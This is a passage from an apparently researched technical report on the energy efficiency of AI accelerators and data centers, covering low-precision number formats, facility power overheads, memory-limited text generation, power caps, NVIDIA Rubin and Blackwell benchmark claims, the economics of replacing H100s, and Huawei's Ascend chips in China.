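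A developer who moves from BF16 training on H100s to NVFP4 training on Rubin would see a gain between these figures. If 22 to 67% of the running time benefits from the shorter format, as the measured speedups suggest, and the rest speeds up in line with BF16, efficiency would rise about 1.5- to 4-fold. A developer who already used FP8 on the H100 would gain less from the change of format.

According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA advertised Rubin at launch as having 3.5 times Blackwell's speed in training and five times its speed in inference, with both chips using the same number format, NVFP4. Rubin also draws more power, so its gains in performance per watt are smaller than those figures.

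### How many halvings remain

Precision can be halved twice more, from four bits to two and then to one. If each halving doubled efficiency, the two together would raise it about as much as four years of growth at 40% a year.

Even that is optimistic, because the scales also take up storage. With a half-bit of scale per number, as in NVFP4, storage would fall from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then 1.5, a factor of three instead of four. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead but make the scales less precise. Smaller multipliers would save almost no energy, because a 4-bit multiplication already uses so little. Scaling Horowitz's 16-bit figure by the square rule gives about 0.04 picojoules, compared with 0.9 for a 32-bit floating-point addition. Chips add many products together to spread out the energy of that addition, but they can't avoid it. Current methods also leave little room to use fewer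 bits without losing accuracy, since models already diverge when every linear layer uses four bits.

The claim that shorter formats are nearly used up looks right for chips' specifications, but less so for the work that operators run. Developers who still train in BF16 can move all the way to four bits, and better software could raise the gain from 20% towards a factor of two or more. These changes could raise efficiency in use for several years without any new format.

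One of several proposals for going further is to restrict weights to −1, 0 and 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per weight and replaces multiplication with adding, subtracting or skipping. Microsoft researchers tested this in 2024 with a model called BitNet b1.58, which matched a 16-bit model with 3 billion weights. But they kept activations at eight bits, and 3 billion weights is less than 1% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's size. Such weights also save only memory and data movement, not multiplications, on chips that have no arithmetic for them.

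Logarithmic numbers store only an exponent, which can have a fractional part. Multiplying them takes little energy because it only requires adding the exponents, but adding the numbers themselves requires converting them to ordinary numbers and back. Dally proposes doing most of that conversion once per sum instead of once per product. The format's values are spaced by a constant ratio, which keeps the worst relative rounding error small. With four bits, Dally gives a maximum error of 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. The format therefore gets more accuracy out of four bits, which might make three bits workable, but it saves little energy in multiplication because 4-bit multiplication already uses little. Dally's evidence is a set of calculated errors and a circuit design in a patent application, and doesn't include a large model trained this way.

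Better scales also improve accuracy without adding bits. Dally suggests letting the largest values in a block overflow when that reduces the average error. Agrusa and colleagues use a related method called Four Over Six, which chooses between two scales for each block.

Exploiting sparsity, or skipping zeros, has the strongest evidence because NVIDIA already sells chips that do it. Dally would extend it to activations and to patterns in which more than half the values are zero. The same small test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, with negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT. That is about ten times the B200's rated FP4 efficiency. But the chip covered only 0.153 square millimeters and reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where it runs slowly. BERT is also very small by current standards.

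Sparsity saves a smaller share of storage as numbers get shorter, because the chip must record where the zeros are, and that record stays the same size. If two of every four numbers are zero, there are six possible patterns, which take three bits to record. Four 16-bit numbers then shrink from 64 bits to 35, a saving of 45%, while four 4-bit numbers shrink from 16 bits to 11, a saving of 31%.

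## From the rated chip to useful work in a data center

Rated performance per watt is a chip's full computing speed divided by the power the chip alone uses. In a working data center, other equipment uses more than half of the peak power, and chips that generate text often use only a small part of their arithmetic speed. The useful work an operator gets from a megawatt therefore also depends on cooling, memory and software.

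### How much power reaches the accelerators

Epoch AI splits the facility overhead into three factors: 1.53 for the other parts of each server, 1.14 for IT equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. They multiply to 2.44, so accelerators get about 41% of a facility's peak power. A data center that draws 100 megawatts would divide them like this:

| Use of the power | Factor | Megawatts | Extra accelerators if the factor fell to 1 |
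|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 28.6 | 40% |
| Network switches and management computers | 1.14 | 8.8 | 14% |
| CPUs, links and storage inside the servers | 1.53 | 21.7 | 53% |
| Accelerators | – | 41.0 | – |

If all three factors fell to 1, the same supply could run 2.44 times as many accelerators, a gain equal to about 2.7 years of efficiency growth at 40% a year. Operators could make this gain only once, because no factor can fall below 1. In practice they can't reach 1, because the CPUs and network links are necessary and the heat from all this equipment has to be removed from the building. Cutting the cooling factor from 1.4 to 1.2 would free enough power for 17% more accelerators.

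The 1.4 is the average of the Uptime Institute's estimate of 1.44 for data centers above 30 megawatts and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.35 for AI data centers. It applies to a facility at full load rather than over a whole year. The other two factors come from NVIDIA's specifications and reference design for the GB200, which pairs B200 chips with NVIDIA's own CPUs. Actual sites will differ. For example, Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

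Newer chips can reduce the cooling overhead somewhat. In the SemiAnalysis review *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) note that Rubin works with coolant at 45°C, so a data center built for it could do without chillers. They still assume the same cooling overhead for Rubin as for other liquid-cooled chips, because most data centers must accommodate several kinds of system.

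### The energy of moving data

Much of the energy used inside the accelerator goes into fetching numbers. Most of a computer's working data is held in DRAM, which sits on separate memory chips. Horowitz estimated that, for 45-nanometer chips, reading 32 bits from DRAM takes 640 picojoules, 128 times as much as reading them from a small on-chip memory and about 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

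High-bandwidth memory is also DRAM, but it sits beside the processor, so its signals travel a shorter distance. Power measurements allow a rough estimate of the energy it uses. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured accelerators running Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The H100 drew about 20% of its rated power when idle and 50 to 60% while generating text, so generating text added 210 to 280 watts. If the memory was delivering its full 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the added energy was 8 to 10 picojoules per bit, or 250 to 330 picojoules for 32 bits. This estimate covers everything the chip does to generate text, so the memory alone would use less. But if the memory ran at half speed, the estimate would double.

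Sending data from one chip to another also takes energy, although good figures are scarce. Golden and colleagues report that moving a byte 161 millimeters across the Cerebras CS-3, a processor made from an entire wafer, takes 34,454 times less energy than an H100 system needs. However, their published formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them, so the ratio is unreliable. It is still plausible that the CS-3 uses less energy to move data, because a signal that leaves a chip has to charge much larger connections than one that stays on the silicon.

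### Why generating text leaves arithmetic idle

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and stores intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the KV cache from memory.

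The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic determines whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed. To run at full speed in FP16, an H100 has to do nearly 600 operations for each number it reads, or about 295 per byte. In decoding for a single user, the chip reads two bytes for each weight and uses the weight for one multiplication and one addition. At that rate of one operation per byte, the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time.

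The weights of Llama-3.1-8B in FP16 take up 16 billion bytes. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read them, while the arithmetic would take only 0.016 milliseconds. The H100 can therefore generate at most about 209 tokens per second for one user.

| H100 in FP16 | At rated speed and power | Decoding for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 3.35 |
| Watts | 700 | 350–420 |
| Trillion FLOP per joule | 1.41 | 0.008–0.010 |
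| Joules per token | 0.011 | 1.7–2.0 |

Delivered efficiency is about 150 to 180 times lower than rated efficiency because arithmetic speed falls by 99.7%, while power falls by only 40 to 50%.

Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can then produce a token for each of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of a GB200 rack with 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 in return:

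1. In four bits, the weights take up 500 billion bytes. The rack's memory delivers 576 trillion bytes per second, so reading them takes 0.87 milliseconds, or about 870 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. This time is the same for any number of users.
2. Each user has a separate KV cache, and reading it adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer.
3. Each user also needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, 1 for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer.
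4. The rack can do arithmetic for one group's prompts while it reads memory for another group's answers, so the slower of the two sets the total time.

With 100 users, memory takes about 920 milliseconds and arithmetic 150, so the arithmetic circuits are busy 16% of the time. The two times become equal at about 870 users. (Epoch AI also gives the arithmetic time for the answer as 0.3 milliseconds, which would raise that number to almost 1,100.) Adding still more users slows each answer without increasing the rack's total output.

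Real systems fall short of even these limits. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference measurements. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per token. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other. These losses cut the rack's estimated output from around 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

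Coding agents depend even more on memory. An agent calls the model again after each step, and most of the text it sends is the same as before. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. A system that keeps the KV cache from the previous step can skip most of the prompt's arithmetic, but it needs somewhere to store the cache. A server with eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens in high-bandwidth memory, compared with 22 million for eight B200s. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same amount on both servers. The space left for the cache therefore roughly doubles, an advantage that FLOP/s per watt doesn't measure.

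Rated efficiency can therefore rank chips in the wrong order for inference. Rubin is about as efficient as the B300 in FP16, but Ibarra and colleagues report that its memory is 2.8 times as fast. Its rated power is only 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, so it can read 1.7 to 2.2 times as many bytes per joule.

Rubin can also read fewer bytes by storing each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, although its arithmetic goes no lower than four bits. Each table is shared by 512 weights and adds an eighth of a bit per weight, for a total of 3.125 bits. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, this takes 1,094 billion bytes, compared with about 1,488 billion in MXFP4. If reading weights is the only limit, decoding could be up to 1.36 times as fast. The chip multiplies these weights in FP8, at half its FP4 speed, but that matters little when memory bandwidth is the limit. It is not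 yet known whether models stay accurate with so few values.

### Measuring power under load

Chips vary widely in how much of their rated power they use while decoding. MLPerf and its energy benchmark, MLPerf Power, mainly cover conventional CPUs and GPUs, so Golden and colleagues measured a wider range of hardware themselves.

| Accelerator | Idle, share of rated power | Decoding, share of rated power |
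|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| Intel Gaudi | 30% | 45–60% |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 80% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% |

During prefill, all of the chips drew 75 to 100% of their rated power. But an operator who reserves the full rated power for every NVIDIA chip would leave much of it unused during decoding.

High idle power matters most for hardware that is often idle. Golden and colleagues calculate that the CS-3 must be working at least 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. The comparison is not quite even, because they read GPU power from sensors on the chips but read Cerebras and SambaNova power from the units that supply the rack, which includes the power used by equipment around the chips. This difference may explain part of the higher idle figures. The test also used a small model and few simultaneous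 users, which keeps NVIDIA's chips far from full load.

"Per megawatt" can also refer to different kinds of power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt, using the measured power of the accelerators alone. SemiAnalysis instead divides by the power a utility has to provide for the whole facility. With an overhead of 2.44, a chip that draws 60% of its rated power would score about four times as high by the first measure as by the second. The first measure is suited to comparing chips, but an operator limited by power needs something closer to the second.

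Artificial Analysis found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, serve far more agents per megawatt than the older Hopper generation. Part of that lead may come from software tuning. NVIDIA supplied the settings for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis worked out its own for the H200, a Hopper chip, and warned that these might leave more room for improvement.

The speed at which each user receives text affects the result even more. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two Rubin results from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in November 2026:

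| Simultaneous requests | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for the first token, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |

Total output differs 61-fold between the two runs. If both used the same amount of hardware, tokens per provisioned megawatt also differ 61-fold. A comparison between two chips therefore means little unless both run at the same speed per user.

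### Ten times and thirty times more tokens per megawatt

NVIDIA has advertised two large gains for Rubin over Blackwell. The first is a tenfold rise in tokens per megawatt over the GB200, from tests that the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on 8,000-token prompts with 1,000-token answers. The tenfold gain applies at about 150 tokens per second per user. CoreWeave compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, run on that year's software.

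Ibarra and colleagues put the same Rubin data next to their own measurements of Blackwell from July 2026, recalculated to count power in the same way. Rubin's advantage per megawatt depends heavily on the speed and on the baseline:

| Tokens per second per user | Compared with GB200, 2025 software | Compared with GB300, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3× | About 2× |
| 150 | About 10× | Between 2× and 4× |
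| 200 | About 6× | About 4× |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4× |

The GB300 is the fairer baseline for anyone choosing between current systems. At 150 tokens per second, using the 2025 GB200 as the baseline instead raises the advantage by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second also calls for caution, because the GB300 can barely reach that speed and produces very little when it does. The review's introduction describes this as a gain over the GB200, but according to the review's own data, the GB200 can't serve users that fast.

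Some features of the test put Rubin at a disadvantage. Rubin's software was at an early stage, while Blackwell's had had more than a year of improvements, so the gap with the GB300 may widen. DeepSeek R1 is also small by 2026 standards, and Rubin's larger and faster memory should help more with bigger models and longer conversations. However, CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

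The twofold gain at low speeds is close to the gain expected from the specifications. From the B300 to Rubin, rated FP4 efficiency rose 1.4- to 1.8-fold and bytes per joule rose 1.7- to 2.2-fold. At higher speeds, each rack can serve fewer users at once, so Blackwell's output drops sharply, while Rubin's drops less.

Even so, Rubin delivers only a small fraction of its rated efficiency at high speeds. At 300 tokens per second per user, it generated 96,446 tokens per second for each megawatt of facility power, or 10.4 joules per token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and this test had eight input tokens for every output token, so each output token took about 0.67 trillion operations, excluding attention. With facility power at 2.44 times chip power, the chips did roughly 0.16 trillion operations per joule, about 1% of their rated FP4 efficiency.

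In the second and larger claim, NVIDIA reports up to 30 times more tokens per megawatt for Rubin than for the GB300 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. The test, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code with their original timing and growing context. NVIDIA took the measurements itself and published them before SemiAnalysis had reviewed them.

Most of the "up to 30 times" gap between Rubin and the GB300 probably exists because the GB300 is close to its maximum speed for this model at 160 tokens per second, where its output is very low. The figure would then be accurate for an operator who needs that speed but far too high for one who can accept 50 tokens per second. Rubin's memory also helps in long sessions, but bytes per joule rose only about twofold. An old baseline can't explain the gap, since the GB300 was NVIDIA's best system before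 Rubin.

Such ratios can vary widely between AI models, even for the same two chips. In NVIDIA's comparisons with the older H200, the GB300's advantage per megawatt is up to 15-fold with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 40-fold with DeepSeek R1 and 80-fold with Kimi K3. The last figure is partly due to poorly optimized software on the H200. Quilici and colleagues write that neither NVIDIA nor the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had focused on making Kimi K3 run well on Hopper chips such as the H200.

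### Inference capacity has grown faster than rated computing

An index that includes memory measures inference performance better than FLOP/s alone. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Its unit is the GB300, just as older measures count H100-equivalents.

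In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the same chips, drawing the same power, so the growth factor for agentic capacity per watt was 4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8 times that for 8-bit FLOP/s per watt.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory speed was also growing faster than computing capacity, but by a smaller margin. Total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing capacity 3.4-fold, a ratio of 1.2. Epoch AI expected that if memory speed kept growing faster, arithmetic would become the limit in the long run, and inference capacity would then grow only as fast as computing capacity. The 1.8 covers a single year in which buyers were moving to newer chips, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

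Faster growth in inference capacity means the same chips and power can serve more users than one would estimate from FLOP/s figures, but it doesn't reduce the power that a year's chips need.

### Hardware, software and smaller models

Tokens per megawatt have increased because of new hardware, better serving software and changes in the models. The July 2026 comparison of Rubin with the GB300 comes closest to isolating the effect of hardware. In it, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at ordinary response speeds and about four times as many at fast ones.

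Cost figures from Ibarra and colleagues suggest that better software raised the output of a GB200 about 1.7-fold between 2025 and July 2026, at 200 tokens per second per user, with no new chips or extra power. At that speed, a token from Rubin costs a fifth as much as one from a GB200 with 2025 software, but a third as much as one from a GB200 in July 2026. The estimate assumes that the hourly cost of a GB200 is the same in both cases. At low speeds, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.4-fold. Both estimates are rough because CoreWeave supplied the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis the later ones.

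Speculative decoding is one of the most effective software methods. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the weights can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold for decoding and 1.6- to 2-fold for total output. The method helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit, because checking extra tokens adds arithmetic. Operators who already use it can't get the same gain again.

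Software can also change which chip ranks higher. In one of the AgentX tests of performance per dollar, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 until August 21, 2026, when improvements to vLLM gave the B200 the lead. Golden and colleagues found that turning off current software optimizations on H100s made each token take up to 2.14 times as long.

The third source of gains is models that need less computation for the same work. None of these comparisons measure it, because each runs the same model on both systems. A model that uses half as many weights per token needs about half the arithmetic for those weights and, at small batch sizes, about half the memory traffic. If it does the job equally well, useful work per joule can nearly double without any change to the chip. Epoch AI expects small models to keep catching up with today's best models, and expects a shortage of computing to push everyday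 users towards the small ones.

Changes in a model's design can save energy even when they add operations. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention but greatly reduces the data the chip has to read. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the chip generates tokens faster despite doing more FLOP per token.

The largest models are getting bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights as K2.6, so a rack may generate fewer tokens per megawatt with the newer model even if each token is more useful. Token counts from different years are therefore a poor way to compare efficiency unless they come from the same model, or from models that do the same work equally well.

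## How operators trade chips against power

Operators can partly make up for scarce power with extra chips, and for scarce chips with extra power. An accelerator held below its rated power runs more slowly but does more work per joule, so the same amount of power can run more accelerators.

### Why a slower chip does more work per joule

A transistor's switching energy is proportional to the square of its voltage, while a chip's top speed is roughly proportional to the voltage. At 80% of its usual voltage, a chip runs at about 80% of its speed and uses 0.8² = 64% of the energy per operation. Its power, which is speed times energy per operation, falls to 0.8³ = 51%. The same amount of power can then run 1.95 times as many chips, which together do 1.95 × 0.8 = 1.56 times as much computing.

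That calculation assumes all the power goes into switching. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that memory draws up to 120 watts on an H100 and 220 watts on an H200, and that the memory's clock stays the same when a power limit slows the processor. Leakage also continues, and a slower processor leaks for longer during each operation. Each chip also needs servers and network links, which add about 520 watts for a 700-watt chip, based on Epoch AI's factors of 1.53 and 1.14. Cooling multiplies all of this power by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which speed is best.

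The table shows how much computing a fixed supply can support, relative to chips at full voltage. The second case assumes that memory and leakage draw a constant 200 of the chip's 700 watts, which is a simplification because leakage falls somewhat with voltage.

| Voltage and speed | All 700 W used for switching | 200 W of the 700 W fixed | Also counting 520 W of other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
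| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 2.04 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.36 | 0.88 |

With servers and networking included, the gain almost disappears. At 80% speed, the operator needs 25% more chips to do the same work as before. If switching takes S watts at full speed and another F watts are fixed, total computing at relative speed s is proportional to

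s ÷ (S × s³ + F)

Computing per watt peaks when the switching power, S × s³, has fallen to half of the fixed power, F. If F is more than twice S, slowing the chips only reduces computing per watt.

### What power caps cost in practice

Operators usually set a cap in watts, and the chip lowers its clock and voltage to stay below it. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a computing center in Erlangen, Germany, measured how fast H100s run the language model Llama 3 8B under six caps. The last two columns below show the combined output of all the chips that a fixed power supply can run, calculated from those speeds and assuming that the operator reserves the full cap for every chip.

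| Cap | Tokens per second per chip | Share of full speed | Output of a fixed supply, chips only | Output, with 520 W of other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 2,191 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 600 W | 2,155 | 98% | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 500 W | 2,028 | 93% | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 400 W | 1,833 | 84% | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| 300 W | 1,473 | 67% | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 200 W | 781 | 36% | 1.25 | 0.60 |

If only the chips' power is counted, a 300-watt cap gives the largest gain in output from the same power, 57%. Counting the other equipment cancels that gain, and the best cap becomes 400 or 500 watts, with a gain of 11%. Training gives a similar result. A 400-watt cap cut training speed by 18%, from 30,271 to 24,853 tokens per second, but the same power can run enough extra chips to raise total output by 9%. The 11% and 9% gains are larger than the 1% in the simple model, probably because memory limits the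 speed of some of the work, so that work doesn't slow down with the processor.

*AI Application Benchmarking* puts the H100's most efficient power cap at 300 to 400 watts, but that estimate includes only 25 watts per chip for the rest of the server. According to the paper, slowing down an expensive accelerator can also cost more than the energy saved is worth.

The best power cap depends on the workload, and a cap set too low can sharply reduce performance. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, tested two of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 cards, which can draw up to 600 watts each. With one request at a time, the cards generated about 48 tokens per second at any cap from 400 to 600 watts. At 300 watts, speed fell 3.1-fold and the server's energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. With four requests arriving each second, however, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest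 energy per token, 4% below the 400-watt cap.

The H200's memory can use most of a low power budget. Ujeniya and colleagues capped an H200 at 200 watts during a memory-heavy test. The processor dropped to its lowest clock speed, 345 megahertz, but the chip still drew about 250 watts.

At the other extreme, a cap may have no effect. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models with about 4 billion weights on an H200. While generating text, the chip usually drew less than 300 watts, so caps between 280 and 700 watts changed its speed by less than 3%. Fixing the processor's clock at a lower speed saved 20 to 32% of the energy for answers of up to 4,000 tokens, in most cases with about 1% less output.

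In one test, a fivefold cut in clock speed reduced power only about 1.5-fold, because most of the power did not depend on the clock. The test software left the processor idle more than half the time, so when the clock slowed, the work mostly expanded into that idle time. Well-tuned servers have less idle time to absorb a slowdown.

A power cap that doesn't slow a chip can still help a power-limited operator, who can reserve 280 watts for the chip instead of 700. But the operator then has to keep the chip on work that the cap doesn't slow. Ma and colleagues found that a 280-watt cap cut speed by up to 44% when the chip served many users and generated long answers.

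### Fitting more chips into 150 megawatts

Meta made this trade-off when it planned a 150-megawatt data center for NVIDIA's GB200 chips, which can draw up to 1,200 watts each. It had to choose a power limit based on simulated performance 6 to 12 months before the chips became generally available, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. The other two columns in the table determine the number of chips.

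| Power limit per chip | Speed per chip | Chips that fit | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 120% | 106% |

Limiting each chip to 1,000 watts cuts its power use by 17%, but only 15% more chips fit within the same power budget, because every added chip needs its own networking and server equipment. Below 1,000 watts, the chip's memory also slows down, losing 15% of its bandwidth at 800 watts.

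Meta chose 960 watts, which allowed about 86,000 chips instead of 74,000 and raised the planned total computing by around 11%, close to the 9 to 11% calculated above from the H100 measurements. Buying 16% more chips for 11% more computing makes sense only for a company that can get chips more easily than power, and Meta calls power the tighter constraint.

After installation, the number of chips was fixed at about 83,000, partly because of limits in the network, so spare power could only make the existing chips faster. Measurements showed that the racks drew less power than planned, so Meta raised each chip's power limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3%. Software that adjusts the limits during operation added about 2% more.

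NVIDIA now offers power sharing as part of its data center designs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), NVIDIA's Max-Q approach shifts power around a site as needs change and fits 30% more AI infrastructure into the same power supply. If the extra chips added computing at the same rate as in Meta's plan, that 30% increase in equipment would provide about 20% more computing.

### Rubin's two power settings

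The reported increase in Rubin's rated power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts makes the opposite trade, using more power to get more computing from each chip. The figure comes from the investment bank KeyBanc, as reported by Tom's Hardware, not from NVIDIA. Hashrate Index lists 1.8 kilowatts as the "Max Q" setting and 2.3 as "Max P", so buyers may be able to choose between them.

If all the extra power went into faster switching, 28% more power would raise the chip's speed by only about 8.5%, because the cube root of 1.28 is about 1.085. Total power would rise by less than 28%, since servers and networking don't use more power when the chip runs faster. With Epoch AI's overhead factors, it would rise by 16%, and computing per megawatt would fall by about 6%. Work that depends on memory could gain much more. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's memory bandwidth rose from 13 to 22.2 trillion bytes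 per second, although it is unclear how much of this needed the extra power.

A buyer with spare power and too few chips would prefer the higher power setting, while a buyer whose site has no spare power would usually prefer the lower one. NVIDIA's choice suggests that many customers find chips harder to get than power. But it could also be a response to competition. Tom's Hardware expects AMD's rival MI455X to draw about 1.7 kilowatts and says NVIDIA wanted to be clearly faster.

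The manufacturing benefit suggests more directly that chips are scarce. A higher power rating lets NVIDIA sell more of the processors that reach their target speed only at a higher voltage. This yields more usable chips from the same wafers but uses more electricity.

### When to replace an old chip

Meta's figures also show what a power-limited operator gains from newer chips. Meta's 150-megawatt site could support 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200 chips at 960 watts. Each GB200 chip does 2.4 times the work of an H100, so replacing all the H100s with the 86,000 GB200s would raise the site's computing 1.9-fold.

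If a second 150-megawatt site were available, the operator could put the new chips there and keep the H100s running. Total computing would then be 2.9 times the original.

The break-even price depends on whether power is the limit. In Meta's plan, an H100 uses about 1.39 kilowatts and a GB200 chip about 1.74, including each chip's share of the facility's other power use. If power is plentiful, the H100's purchase price doesn't affect whether to keep running it, because the owner has already paid it. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip is worth running as long as an hour of its computing earns more than about 10 cents for electricity plus the cost of staff and repairs.

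If power is the limit, the H100 also has to earn more than a new chip would from the same power. Suppose, for illustration, that a GB200 chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network. Spread over five years without interest, that is $1.14 an hour. The table compares one megawatt of each chip when the computing an H100 does in an hour sells for $2.40.

| Per megawatt, per hour | Keep the H100s | Replace with GB200s |
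|---|---|---|
| Chips | 720 | 573 |
| Computing, in H100s | 720 | 1,376 |
| Revenue | $1,728 | $3,302 |
| Cost of the new chips | – | $655 |
| Electricity | $75 | $75 |
| Left over | $1,653 | $2,572 |

Replacing the H100s leaves an extra $919 an hour, or about $8 million a year per megawatt. More generally, if an hour of H100 computing sells for p and a new chip costs k per hour, replacement pays when

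p > 0.87 × k

The break-even price is about $1.00 an hour if the new chip costs $50,000 and $2.00 if it costs twice as much. The price of electricity doesn't affect this because the site uses all its power either way. A higher price for computing makes a power-limited owner more willing to scrap H100s, since the new chips bring in more revenue per watt.

The table also shows that an operator with chips but nowhere to run them would earn $2,572 an hour from another megawatt, before paying for the building and staff. That is about 34 times the cost of the electricity, so the operator could afford to pay far more than the usual price to get power sooner.

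These figures leave out the cost of refitting a building and the computing lost during the work. They also hold only if the operator can buy GB200 chips at the stated price. If new chips are scarce and other sites have power for them, replacing an H100 means giving up everything the new chip could earn elsewhere, and replacement is no longer profitable.

### Is an H100 worth more than it used to be?

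Patel claimed in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. The evidence moderately supports this for rental prices. Patel puts the market price at about $2 an hour in 2024, and the highest rate in the new contracts, $2.40, is 20% above that.

Patel's figure of about $1 an hour in a market with unlimited new chips assumes that each generation triples or quadruples performance and costs 1.5 to 2 times as much. With Meta's 2.4-fold gain for training, the price would fall less, to between $1.25 and $1.67, which is still well below $2.40.

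The break-even calculation helps show which input is scarce. At $2.40 an hour, owners at full sites should be replacing their H100s if they can buy new chips at close to the prices assumed here. The long contracts for H100s suggest that owners are keeping them, which points to a shortage of new chips more than a shortage of power, but delays in installing new chips could also be the reason. Patel mentions both causes and says several cloud companies have had data center delays.

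The claim is weaker if "worth" means the chip's value as an asset. A used H100 rented for three more years at $2.40 an hour would bring in about $63,000, while a new one in 2024, rented for five years at $2, would bring in about $88,000. The used chip would need to run for more than four years at $2.40 to match that.

### Huawei's chips in China

In China, where power is plentiful and chips are scarce, data centers use Huawei's accelerators even though US export controls keep them slower and less efficient than NVIDIA's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home.

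In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated from the cooling equipment that its four AI buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Three appeared to be running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the total comes to around 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

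If the four buildings have similar capacities, the ones that are running provide about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. With the same server and network overheads as above, H100s would provide about 820 and B200s about 1,400. These ratios are rough because Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips partly from the buildings' power, which required assumptions about how much power each Huawei chip needs.

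At a power-limited American site, chips with less than half the H100's efficiency would be early candidates for replacement. In Horinger, the alternative to running such chips is to leave the power unused. Huawei can use more electricity to make up for some of its chips' low efficiency, but not for its limited chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing capacity as NVIDIA, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

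High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow enough that the low performance of each chip starts to matter more by 2028. Even if smuggled memory then amounted to ten times China's domestic supply, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

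## Whether chip output is outgrowing efficiency

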